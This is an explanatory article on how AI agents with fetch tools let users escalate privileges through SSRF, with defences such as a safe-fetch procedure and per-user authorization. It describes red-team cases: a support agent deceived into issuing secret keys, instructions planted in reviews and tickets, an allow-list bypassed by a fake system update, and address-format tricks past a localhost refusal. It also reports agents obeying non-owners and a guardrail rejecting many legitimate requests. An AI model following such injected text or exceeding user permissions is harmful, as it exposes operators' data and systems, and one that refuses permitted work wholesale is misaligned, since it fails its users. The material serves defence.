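In its demonstration, Bishop Fox created a new account and explored the system through the assistant. It found four local services that the account could reach and the range of ticket numbers in use. It also found that the signer, the component that appears to issue proof of each user's role, had a metadata service that gave out secret keys to a user who should not have had them. This service is separate from a cloud provider's metadata service but had a similar weakness. With the keys, the new user obtained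 the role of a support agent and then got into other customers' accounts.

The keys were more valuable than any single page because they would get the user into other parts of the system, including a service that correctly checks for the support role. Another Bishop Fox walkthrough of the exercise combines SSRF with an API that checks whether a user's access token is valid but not whether it was meant for that API. The API then returns data the user had no right to see.

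Otto-Support is weaker evidence about ordinary requests than the trace at Marlow might suggest. The model recognized some of the actions as malicious or unauthorized, and Bishop Fox had to deceive and pressure it into performing them. The new account could also add notes to other customers' tickets, which let Bishop Fox plant text for the agent to read, so the demonstration mixes direct requests with prompt injection. Because Bishop Fox added the weaknesses deliberately, the exercise shows how they can combine but not how common they are in real support systems.

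Players can also send commands directly to the MCP server, without having to get the model to issue them. Marlow's visitor can't do this because they have only the chat window. An employee on the company network might be able to, if the server that runs the fetch tool accepts connections from other machines on that network.

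## How to tell an escalation from intended access

When an employee and an anonymous visitor each ask Marlow's assistant for the dashboard, only the visitor gains new access. The tool call and the dashboard's log entry are identical in both cases, so identifying the escalation requires knowing who asked and what that person can use without the agent.

Much of the research on agents defines escalation in a way that omits cases where the user gains the access. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an outside attacker who victimizes the user by planting data for the agent to read, which gives the attacker access to the user's private data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the user's direct queries are benign. These assumptions suit a personal assistant that reads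 its owner's email, but at Marlow the user gains the access and the operator is the victim.

### A test for one user

Some set notation makes the comparison exact. It is an improvised notation, not one from the literature:

- R(p) is what user p can use directly, without the agent.
- F is what the fetch tool can use.
- I(p) is what the operator means to grant p through the agent.

The user's excess, F − (R(p) ∪ I(p)), is everything the tool can use (F) except what the user p could open anyway (R(p)) and what the operator meant to give them (I(p)). Anything in the excess is an escalation if p can obtain its content or cause its effect.

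Suppose Marlow's assistant holds no credentials, Marlow intends no grants, and the server still allows the older version of AWS's metadata service. F then contains the public website, the dashboard, the administration API and the metadata service. It doesn't contain the staff wiki, because the tool gets only the wiki's login form. A visitor can open the website directly, so the visitor's excess is the other three. An employee can also open the dashboard, so the employee's excess is the administration API and the metadata service. An administrator can open everything in F, so the administrator has no excess.

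Now Marlow gives the assistant a shared wiki token, a secret string that works like a password, so that employees can ask about company policies. This adds the wiki to F. Employees could already read the wiki, so the token gives new access only to visitors. The visitor's excess rises to four, while the employee's stays at two.

So far F lists only what the tool itself can open. The credentials from the metadata service also open Marlow's cloud storage, and the visitor could get those credentials only through the tool, so the storage belongs in F too. It also belongs in R(administrator), because an administrator can log in to the server and get the same credentials.

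| Marlow's setup | Visitor's excess | Employee's excess | Administrator's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials | 3: dashboard, administration API, metadata service | 2: administration API, metadata service | 0 |
| Shared wiki token added | 4: the same and the wiki | 2: unchanged | 0 |
| Storage opened by the metadata credentials also counted | 5: the same and the storage | 3: the same and the storage | 0 |
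| As in the row above, but with IMDSv2 required | 3: dashboard, administration API, wiki | 1: administration API | 0 |

If the tool sends only plain GET requests, requiring IMDSv2 stops both visitors and employees from using it to reach the metadata service and the storage. Revoking the wiki token would help only against visitors.

The counts don't measure harm. The dashboard, which shows order volumes, and the administration API, which can delete customers, each count as one item. For a real review, Marlow should list operations instead of whole services. This can also reveal excess access that a list of services would omit. If the wiki has pages that only the personnel department may read, a token that opens every page gives other employees access to them, and the employee's excess in the second row is larger than two.

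### What to put in each set

R(p) depends on a person's location as well as their identity. An employee working from home can't open the dashboard directly, because it answers only on the company network, but they can reach it through the assistant. The dashboard is therefore part of their excess when they are at home. Marlow may be happy for staff to see order volumes from home, or it may have restricted the dashboard to the office on purpose. The test can't determine which is true, but it does show that someone has to decide whether to allow this access.

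The decision belongs in I(p), which is also the easiest set to get wrong. Suppose Marlow wants visitors to check their orders through the assistant. The order system is internal, so visitors need the assistant to reach it, and this access is intended. But it should cover only the status of each visitor's own orders, and a lookup that accepts any order number also exposes everyone else's. The shop chatbot that returned another customer's email address failed in the same way.

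An operator who fills in I(p) only after an incident can declare any escalation intended. The test is useful only if the operator writes down the grants beforehand and treats any unlisted access as not granted. "Works as designed" is a good answer to a security report if the design specifies who may use the tool.

Some items in an excess are not yet escalations, because the user can't get anything from them through the tool. For example, a database that doesn't use HTTP may return nothing useful to the tool, and blind SSRF returns no content to the user. A route that deletes an account is an escalation even if the reply is empty, because the user has caused the deletion. Marlow should keep items that users can't yet obtain on its list, since a software update may make them obtainable.

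### SSRF as an access-control failure

On this account, SSRF is more a missing permission check than a failure to clean up input. OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of web security risks, now classifies it similarly. SSRF used to be a separate category, ranked tenth, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025). OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) includes it in Broken Access Control, which ranks first, and keeps Injection as a separate category, ranked fifth. OWASP explains that it grouped weaknesses by root cause instead of symptom wherever it could.

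MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* now groups the visitor's request (SSRF) with the older problem behind it (the confused deputy) and the absent check (missing authorization).

The classification gives the argument only modest support. OWASP concedes that some overlap among its ten categories is unavoidable, and MITRE calls such categories informal groupings and prohibits using them to label actual vulnerabilities. OWASP's data also doesn't show how common SSRF is, because it covers the whole category. An average of 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses.

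### One agent for many users

Marlow's assistant has the same F for every user. For no user to have an excess, F must fit inside R(p) ∪ I(p) for every user p, so it can contain only what those sets all share.

At Marlow, employees can open everything that visitors can, and administrators can open everything that employees can, so the access all three share is the visitor's access. A fixed policy has to fit the least-privileged user, so the assistant may open the public website and whatever Marlow deliberately grants to visitors.

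A group of users doesn't always have a least-privileged member. A warehouse worker may be able to open the stock system but not payroll, while an accountant can open payroll but not the stock system. An assistant that serves both under one policy is allowed to open neither system, so it has less access than either of them.

The alternative is to compute the policy for each request, so that the tool can use only what the person asking may use. Before each connection, the software has to identify that person, determine what they may open, and apply the answer. Zhang and colleagues apply a principle from 1975 called complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object. An assistant that checks a user's role only when the chat begins would fail this standard if Marlow revoked the role halfway through.

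### When someone else reads the answer

Even a correct check on the person asking may not be enough, because other people may see the answer. Suppose Marlow's staff use the assistant in a group chat that includes a supplier. An employee asks how many orders came in today. The check passes because the employee is allowed to open the dashboard, but the supplier can also read the answer in the chat.

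For content, the test must cover everyone who will see the reply. If V is the set of viewers, a resource may appear in the reply only if it is in R(v) ∪ I(v) for every v in V. For effects, the test usually needs to cover only the person asking. If an administrator has the agent delete an account while the supplier is watching, the supplier has not gained the power to delete accounts.

The problem can also span conversations, because an agent may learn a fact in one and repeat it in another. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a rule for personal agents that remember conversations. Each remembered item m has an audience, Aud(m), the set of people present when the agent recorded it. The software may show m to the model only if all current viewers, V, are in that audience (V ⊆ Aud(m)). Adding a person to a chat can therefore never increase what the agent recalls there. When the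 software can't tell who is present, it assumes anyone might be and uses only public items.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) also applies the rule to summaries. If the agent combines several items into one text that it can't split, that text's audience is the intersection of the items' audiences. For example, a summary of one chat with Ana and Ben and another with Ben and Cara is open only to Ben and the agent's owner. The owner can widen an item's audience only by an explicit grant for that item, and a summary made from the item doesn't inherit the grant.

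Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Retrieval that ignored audiences put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled for the model, while retrieval under the audience rule put them into none. The zero is not very informative, because any correct implementation of the rule would produce it. It was less certain whether the rule would hide too much. Retrieval under the rule found permitted items as often as other methods that enforced the same policy, and more often than unrestricted retrieval, where forbidden items compete for the same limited space. These results assume that the messaging service identifies people correctly.

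For fetched pages, Marlow would need a permission check as well as an audience label. If an employee fetches the dashboard while the supplier is in the chat, the label includes the supplier, and the rule will keep letting the supplier see those figures. A label that is too narrow is harmless. If an employee fetches the dashboard alone, a colleague can't recall the figures from the agent's memory but can ask the agent to fetch the page again.

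A cache creates the same risk with less warning. Many programs save a copy of a fetched page so that they can answer later requests faster. If the cache identifies copies by URL alone, a visitor who requests the customer list can receive the copy saved for an administrator. The visitor's request never reaches the administration API, so adding a login to the API wouldn't prevent the leak. The software must either keep separate copies for each user or repeat the permission check before it returns a copy.

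Tests of existing systems suggest that shared memory often leaks. *GateMem* (2026) tested memory agents that serve several people in an institution and reports that designs that do well on ordinary recall tests remain brittle in this setting. In *PiSAs* (2026), another benchmark of systems with several users, a memory design that included a shared store raised the rate of visibility violations from 11.0% to 36.5%, while private memory kept it at 10.1%. The shared design also raised task completeness from 58.9% to 65.5%, which helps to explain why operators want it. Instructions about privacy did not eliminate the leaks.

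### Who may share an agent

Operators disagree about how to respond when users have different permissions. OpenClaw's developers accept that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that connects messaging apps such as iMessage and Telegram to a language model. A program called the gateway receives the messages on the owner's computer, where the agent can also run other programs.

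OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, for either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. Under this model, the developers close reports as needing no action if they assume hostile users on a shared gateway. They also close reports of missing per-user authorization that mistake the session key for proof of identity, when it only selects a conversation. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can read other users' transcripts on the same gateway. Operators can restrict this, but OpenClaw doesn't consider the default a vulnerability by itself.

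Under the test, OpenClaw sets I(p) equal to F for everyone who may send a message, so nobody has an excess. This position is consistent and published in advance. Its drawback is that the list of people who can message the agent becomes the main access control. OpenClaw tells operators to settle that list first, then limit where the agent can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. It describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", which fits the visitor's request well.

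Marlow's public assistant can't use this model as it stands, because anyone on the internet can message it and Marlow never meant to give strangers access to the administration API. A staff assistant comes closer, because an earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance accepts an agent shared by a company team if everyone is inside the same trust boundary and the agent does only business tasks. But colleagues who trust each other can still have different permissions. Marlow keeps the administration API from its employees partly because anyone can make a mistake or lose a password. The boundary therefore has to include only people with the same access, who may be a smaller group than those who trust each other.

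As OpenClaw points out, isolating each user's memory in separate conversations helps privacy but doesn't limit what each user can make a shared agent do.

An agent may also fail to respect the boundary its owner intended. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks. Each agent had an owner and a virtual machine, but other people could also contact it through Discord and email. In some cases, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

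A second approach keeps one agent for everybody and applies each user's permissions inside it. The simplest version relies on the model to enforce those permissions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on guarding restricted information, such as a salary database, while authorized and unauthorized users asked for it. Privacy scores fell when a model disclosed something to the wrong person, and utility scores fell when it failed to help the right one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and its privacy score started at 99.7 in the first round of conversation and dropped over ten rounds. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9, but it still disclosed some secrets to the wrong person.

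The chat format may contribute to these errors. Yang and colleagues note that the interfaces they tested have a single role for all users, so the software has to write each person's name into the text. A claim about identity therefore reaches the model in the same form as everything else a user types. The benchmark's users were simulated, but leaks under pressure are a reason to check authorization outside the model, whatever the exact scores.

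*Harness-MU* (2026) describes software that moves some of the enforcement outside the model. Each user gets a separate worker that receives only that user's request and some guidance on how to respond. A filter then searches every reply for protected strings and replaces any match with a fixed refusal. This can catch a password copied word for word. It would be less effective for Marlow's dashboard, because the filter can only match text specified in advance and the order count changes every minute. A model could also write "just over two hundred" instead of the number. And a request that deletes an account takes effect before the filter checks the reply.

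A check before the tool runs avoids these problems, but it needs information that agent software often drops. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) shows where this can happen. In its formal model, a query records the user, the text and the agent, but a tool call records only the agent, the tool and the arguments. To apply a rule about users, the software has to trace each call back to the query that caused it. It may also need to send the internal service proof of which user it is acting for, called delegated identity.

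If the check works, per-user enforcement removes the excess and lets staff keep the access they need. But the agent's machine can still reach everything in F, so any code that makes a request without the check restores the whole excess, as Pydantic AI's automatic downloads could have done.

The strictest approach is to give no internal access, including to loopback and metadata addresses, to an agent that outsiders can message. F then contains only public pages, which every visitor can open anyway, so the software doesn't need to identify anyone. Marlow could still let visitors check their orders by adding a separate tool that requires an order number and the matching email address, and returns only the delivery status. Marlow would lose the convenience of having one assistant for everyone.

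Marlow would probably do best with two assistants. The public one would have no internal access beyond the order tool. The staff one could open the wiki and the dashboard, assuming every employee is allowed to read everything in both, but it could not reach the administration API or the metadata service. Neither would give its users more access than they are meant to have, and neither would need a policy for each request. Marlow would need per-user enforcement only if it wanted administrators to manage customer accounts through the same assistant that other employees use.

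### Links that carry their own permission

Hardy, whose compiler overwrote a billing file on a user's behalf, thought that access rules based on names would keep failing. His colleagues first tried adding a system call that let the compiler choose whether to open a file with its own authority or the user's. This would have protected the billing file, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities and that things other than files also needed protecting. An agent with a "fetch as this user" setting would face the same difficulty, because it needs a separate authority for each user and has to pick the right one for every fetch.

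In a thread hosted by W3C (2022), Alan Karp describes the compiler's case as a call with two arguments, where one should use the user's permissions and the other the deputy's. A fetch call usually has only one argument, the URL, which should use the user's permissions.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't name it as the destination. The compiler wouldn't have to check names or decide whose authority to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different.

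An ordinary URL identifies a page but doesn't authorize anyone to read it. The dashboard's URL, http://10.20.0.15/, is the same for every user, and a visitor can guess it. To work as a capability, the URL would need a part that nobody can guess, such as a long random string that Marlow issues to one employee. Document-sharing services similarly offer links that open for anyone who has them. If the employee pasted the dashboard's new URL into the chat, the assistant could open it without knowing who the employee was, because a visitor wouldn't have that URL.

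The dashboard would also have to refuse every request that lacks a valid string, including requests from inside the network. If it kept answering requests without one, the visitor could keep using the plain address. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to their traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Marlow can change its own dashboard, but it can't redesign the cloud provider's metadata service, so it would still have to stop the assistant from fetching that service's address.

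A link that grants access (a capability URL) must be kept secret, which is hard to do in a chat. The link would appear in the transcript and the tool's logs, and everyone in a group chat could copy it. A planted instruction might get the agent to send it elsewhere. If the agent saved the link in a shared memory, a visitor could ask it to open "the dashboard link from earlier", and the agent would again be using one person's permission to serve another. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that an access-control system should both distribute the rights people need to cooperate and limit how far those rights spread. Capability URLs make rights easy to distribute, but limiting their spread takes more work.

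Marlow could make each link read-only, limit it to one page and have it expire within an hour. Better still, its software could keep the link outside the model and give the model a label, such as "page 1", that works only in that employee's session. This is closer to Hardy's design, in which the compiler wouldn't need any file names as text.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, proposes capabilities as a remedy for confused deputies among web agents. This is hard for most operators to adopt because they have many existing services that grant access based on network position or an ordinary login instead. Marlow would have to rewrite each service or put a program in front of it that checks the links, and then block every other route from the assistant to the service.

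## Whether the model's own refusal can protect the network

The easiest way to keep a visitor away from Marlow's dashboard would be for the model to refuse to fetch it, because Marlow wouldn't have to change any internal service or firewall rule. In many agents, the model's judgement is the only check before a tool runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a particular call against a policy.

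### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian used TicketOracle, their concert-ticket application, to measure how often models comply with requests to access internal addresses. The attacker can chat with the assistant and post reviews of events, but only the assistant can reach the administration API. In every attack the attacker supplies the complete internal URL, so the model only has to decide whether to use it.

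Four of the attacks are direct, meaning the attacker types them into the chat. In a port probe, the attacker asks the agent to contact a particular port, and the reply reveals whether a program is listening there. In a data leak, the attacker asks for a page of user records. In a state change, the attacker asks the agent to fetch a URL that deletes a user or an event. A blind attack also changes stored data, but the API returns an empty response. In the fifth attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a review, which the agent reads when an innocent user asks about the event.

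In April 2026, the researchers ran each attack ten times against seven models. They counted a success when the agent made the request and repeated the result in its reply. For the blind attack, they looked for the request in the server's log. The table gives successes out of ten. The hardened prompt in the last column adds a list of permitted URLs.

| Model | Port probe | Data leak | State change | Blind | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
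|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, while every direct attack succeeded against Llama. The application was the same each time, so one that appeared safe could become fully exposed if the operator switched models.

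The mixed results suggest that refusals didn't depend on how much damage a request would do. GPT-oss never disclosed user records when an attacker asked for them directly, but it deleted data in all ten trials. Gemini also deleted data every time when the API confirmed the deletion, yet it refused the blind attack, which has the same effect on the database. If refusals depended on harm or permission, a model should refuse to delete records at least as often as it refuses to disclose them.

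Resistance to planted instructions also didn't predict resistance to direct requests. Qwen and DeepSeek never followed the instructions in the planted review, but direct attacks on them succeeded in 36 and 37 of 40 trials, respectively. An operator who tested only with planted instructions would have considered both models safe.

### What ten trials can show

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that an attack never works. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a 26% success rate would still fail all ten about 5% of the time.

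The ten trials of each attack weren't independent, because they all took place in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. During the port probes, Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. A model that has refused nine times is probably more likely to refuse again, and the same may be true of compliance. Each score may therefore contain little more information than a single trial. A real attacker could also start a new chat after every refusal, so the model wouldn't see its earlier ones.

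Even a low failure rate is dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each new conversation, the chance of at least one success in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred conversations. Anyone on the internet can message Marlow's assistant, and a single success is enough for an attacker to delete an account or copy a set of credentials.

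The researchers didn't optimize their prompts against each model, so a determined attacker might do better. But they found that simple tricks, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, no longer worked reliably on the newer models. Vendors have since released successors to several of the models in the table, so the table isn't a ranking of current products.

The experiment also didn't include a plain request like the one from Marlow's visitor. The published example of a direct attack, which the researchers class as prompt injection, includes a false claim of authority. Such a claim could persuade one model and make another suspicious, so it isn't clear whether an honest request would succeed more or less often. The URLs may matter too, since a path containing "admin" and "delete" looks riskier than http://metrics.marlow.internal/.

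*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats direct prompt injection and confused deputy attacks as separate categories. Its example of a confused deputy attack is a user who asks to see everyone's salaries. That request contains no manipulation for a model trained to notice it, and the same request would be proper if it came from the head of personnel.

### Rules in the prompt

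TicketOracle's hardened prompt lists the URL patterns and event identifiers that the agent may use, and tells the model to answer anything else with a fixed refusal. With this prompt, all four direct attacks failed against all seven models, including Llama. This is a large improvement from a few lines of text, and any operator whose agent has a narrow job should probably add similar instructions.

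Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the allow-list catches forbidden URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them. But the list is part of the prompt, so the model itself has to apply it. To exploit this, the planted review was written as a system update stating that the internal URL was now on the list. Llama followed it in all ten trials, up from six with the ordinary prompt, while GPT-oss dropped from five to zero.

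This doesn't prove that hardening the prompt made Llama weaker, because the researchers also changed the review, adding text specifically to get around the list. Four more successes could also be chance, especially in a single conversation. The result does show that a stranger's text could change how Llama applied the operator's list, presumably because Llama received both as text.

An allow-list also suits TicketOracle better than Marlow, because TicketOracle needs only a few URLs for its events, while Marlow's assistant has to open any public page a visitor mentions. When an operator can write a complete list, ordinary code can enforce it, and nothing written in a review can add an entry.

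### What a model can tell from an address

A model decides whether to fetch a URL by reading its text, before the server looks up the hostname. It can recognize some internal addresses from training, but it can't determine which machine a URL will reach.

In October 2025, Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, spent two days auditing TheLibrarian.io, a personal assistant for email, calendars and documents. According to Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*, the assistant refused to fetch "localhost", the usual name for the loopback address, but accepted the same address in an unusual number format. During the audit, the vendor replaced the fetch tool with one that rejected this format. The new tool seemed to check only what the user had typed, so public hostnames that pointed to internal addresses still worked.

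Mindgard used the assistant to reach a console for starting and stopping the company's programs, the login page of a database tool, and the cloud provider's metadata service, which required no special headers. Mindgard also asked the assistant which internal ports accepted connections, and it answered in ordinary sentences. Mindgard then stopped and reported the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) also records that a logged-in user could reach these services, and adds that an attacker could log in through the database page, which Mindgard hadn't tried.

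The model may not have been responsible for every refusal. Mindgard credits "the AI" but also mentions a restriction that blocked private addresses written in their usual form, which could have been a simple filter in the code. Either way, the check looked at how the address was written instead of where it led.

When Mindgard asked, the assistant also listed its fetch tool's parameters, which included allowed and denied domains. If the list was accurate, the model set these restrictions itself when it supplied the URL, so a person who could persuade it to fetch an internal address could perhaps also persuade it to remove the restriction blocking that address.

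Mindgard also got the assistant to reveal its system prompts. The vendor told the CERT Coordination Center that it doesn't rely on prompt content staying secret. That is a sensible policy, but operators who put their address rules in the prompt should assume that attackers can read the rules and look for an address that satisfies them.

The vendor has since moved web retrieval to a third-party service. That service's requests should now start outside the company's network, so a disguised internal address should not reach anything useful to an attacker.

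### What a model can tell about the person asking

Even if a model knew where every URL led, it would need to know what the user is allowed to open. Unless the software adds trustworthy information about the user, the model can't tell a visitor's request for an internal dashboard from an employee's.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, studied outsiders who get an agent to use a valuable resource for them. The resources included computing power, paid API accounts and private documents. The researchers used a model to generate 300 scenarios with three prompts each, then ran all 900 in simulated environments on OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose developers treat everyone who can message it as trusted. In a paired test, the attacker asked either for the resource or the means to control it, such as an API key, or for the agent to use the resource on the attacker's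 behalf:

| Model | Success when the attacker asks for the resource | Success when the attacker asks the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |

The models usually kept a key secret but would use it to carry out tasks for a stranger. Marlow's visitor makes this second, more successful kind of request by asking for a summary of the dashboard rather than a way into the network.

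These rates probably overstate how readily a model would comply with someone it knew to be an outsider, because a model acting as a personal assistant has good reason to assume that its instructions come from the owner. For the same reason, its refusals offer little protection once other people can message it.

Attacks often failed without the model refusing. Zeng and colleagues attribute about half of the failed attacks on GPT-5.5 to safety or permission concerns, or roughly 5% of all attempts. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, such concerns account for only about 1.4% of attempts, even though attacks succeeded against it least often. In most of the failed attacks on Gemini, the model never used the resource. A successor that is better at using tools could therefore comply more often without being any less cautious.

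Adding a written resource policy to the agent's instructions lowered the success rate from 84.1% to 57.1%. The agent also completed fewer authorized tasks (64.6%, down from 90.4%), so part of the improvement seems to have come from the agent doing less for everyone.

The researchers' defence, ResGate, takes the user's identity from the login session and ignores any claims in the message. A small model classifies what the request would use, and ordinary code compares the result with a list of permissions. The researchers calculated that this lowered the attack success rate to 23.6%, while the success rate for authorized tasks stayed at 89.3%. But 58.7% of attacks still succeeded against private documents and other information, the category closest to Marlow's dashboard. The code blocked outsiders from everything except status checks, so the small model must have labelled the successful requests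 as status checks or as involving no valuable resource. The test conditions were also easier than those in many workplaces, since every attacker was anonymous and every authorized task came from an owner with full permissions.

The best evidence for relying on a model comes from tests that show it the permissions it needs to check. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence that someone had authorized it. For example, a refund might have an active approval in one version and a withdrawn approval in another. Two of the eight configurations, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, which is unsurprising because a refund isn't harmful.

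On 1,215 requests from published access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark of company permissions in which GPT-4.1, an older model, struggled to follow several interacting rules at once.

A good model can therefore apply permissions that it can see. But in these tests, the researchers supplied the policy and reliable evidence with every request, and Marlow's assistant has neither. If Marlow built a system to supply them, ordinary code could usually compare the two without the model, as code did to produce the correct answers for the 1,215 requests. A model would be more useful for policies that exist only as prose, such as a rule that staff may view customer records "when needed for a complaint".

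### Refusal as an added layer

Refusal is still worth having because it takes almost no effort and may stop a request to a service that Marlow forgot to protect. Marlow can also learn from a refused request for a loopback address that someone is exploring its network, if the software records the refusal. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise recommend prompt rules as an initial guardrail, with the main protection in the application and the network.

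A second layer of defence helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. At TheLibrarian.io, adding a text filter behind the model's refusal would have added little, because an address that gets past the model will often get past the filter too. A firewall rule that blocks the connection doesn't depend on how the address is written. It also covers requests the model never evaluates, such as Pydantic AI's automatic downloads.

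Operators who rely on refusal also have to pay for models that refuse well. Mellafe Zuvic reports that 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume services attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These attacks used planted text, individual models varied widely in both groups, and the study measured attempts, not breaches. Still, operators are most likely to choose a cheap model for a public help assistant, which takes instructions from strangers.

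More caution can do more harm than good. When Jing and colleagues had GPT-OSS Safeguard review the requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught one wrong approval and rejected 171 legitimate requests. They warn that users who keep getting false refusals may turn the guardrail off or grant the agent broader permissions. A short instruction about loopback and private addresses would help Marlow more than a general warning to be suspicious.

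The model's judgement should be able to remove access but never grant it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority. If a visitor claims to be an administrator, the model may respond with more caution, but neither the claim nor the model's belief in it should open the administration API.

Marlow can measure what refusal adds by plainly asking the agent to fetch Marlow's internal addresses, each in a new conversation. It should count the fetches that appear in the internal services' logs, because a refusal in the chat doesn't prove that the tool never ran. The results apply only to the model and prompt tested, so Marlow would need to repeat the test whenever it changes either.

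## Checking the address before the connection is made

The URL http://metrics.marlow.internal/ doesn't give the model enough information to be sure where it leads, but the fetch tool has to look up the hostname before it connects. If the tool's code checks the resulting address, 10.20.0.15, against the ranges that work only inside private networks, it can block the visitor's request before connecting. Unlike a refusal, this check doesn't depend on the model or on how the visitor words the message.

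The comparison takes a few lines of code. It is harder to ensure that every request the tool makes goes to the address it checked.

### The safe-fetch procedure

The steps below suit an assistant like Marlow's public one, which should open any public page but nothing internal. They draw on *SSRF vs. Developers* (Wessels, Koch and colleagues, 2024), which surveys defences, and on *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft that is a work in progress and not a standard.

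1. Parse the URL once, with an established parser, and use the result in every later step. If the check and the connection use different parsers, they may disagree about which part of the URL is the host. The tool could then approve one host and contact another.
2. Accept only http and https. This stops users from reading the server's own files through a file: URL. It also keeps them away from older protocols such as Gopher, which can carry commands to services that don't use HTTP.
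3. Convert the host to one standard form. Otherwise a trailing dot or an unusual number format can hide a forbidden host from a list.
4. Look up the hostname and collect all its addresses, in both the older IPv4 format and the newer IPv6 format. This catches public-looking names that lead to internal machines.
5. Reject the request if any of those addresses is not public. A program that can't connect to the first address may try the next, so a single private address among several is a risk.
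6. Connect to an address that passed the check, without looking up the name again. Wessels and colleagues call this IP pinning. It prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a hostname between the check and the connection. The tool still sends the original hostname, because the website may need it to choose the right page and the tool needs it to verify the site's certificate.
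7. Treat every redirect as a new URL and repeat the first six steps. A redirect is a reply that tells the client to request a different URL, and a public page can redirect to a private address.
8. Limit the size of the response and the waiting time, and return the same error for every refused or failed request. If an earlier step fails, this makes it harder to copy data or map the network.

Syed would go further on redirects and not follow them at all by default, but this would break many ordinary links.

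Number formats cause trouble because an IPv4 address is a single number that can be written in several ways, although it is usually written as four parts separated by dots. The dashboard's address, 10.20.0.15, can also be written as 10 × 256³ + 20 × 256² + 0 × 256 + 15 = 169,082,895. Some software accepts http://169082895/ as the same destination, and some also accepts octal and hexadecimal versions. An IPv4 address can also appear inside a longer IPv6 address. TheLibrarian.io's assistant refused "localhost" but accepted the loopback address in one of these alternative formats. Checking the address that the tool is about to contact avoids this problem, because by then the written address has been converted to a number.

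A check can fail at parsing, which looks like the simplest step. Wessels and colleagues found this in LibreX, a search engine that fetched images for its users and was meant to accept only a few domains. Its developers wrote their own code to extract the domain by splitting the URL at slashes and then at dots. The code didn't treat a question mark as the end of the host, so an attacker could name any host and add a permitted domain after the question mark. The code then extracted the permitted domain, and the server connected to the attacker's chosen host. LibreX is written in PHP, which has a built-in URL parser that the developers could have used.

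### Ranges missing from the list

Code that rejects internal addresses needs a complete list of them, which includes more ranges than most developers remember. Besides the loopback and private ranges, internet standards reserve blocks for purposes such as testing network equipment, and companies sometimes use these blocks for internal machines.

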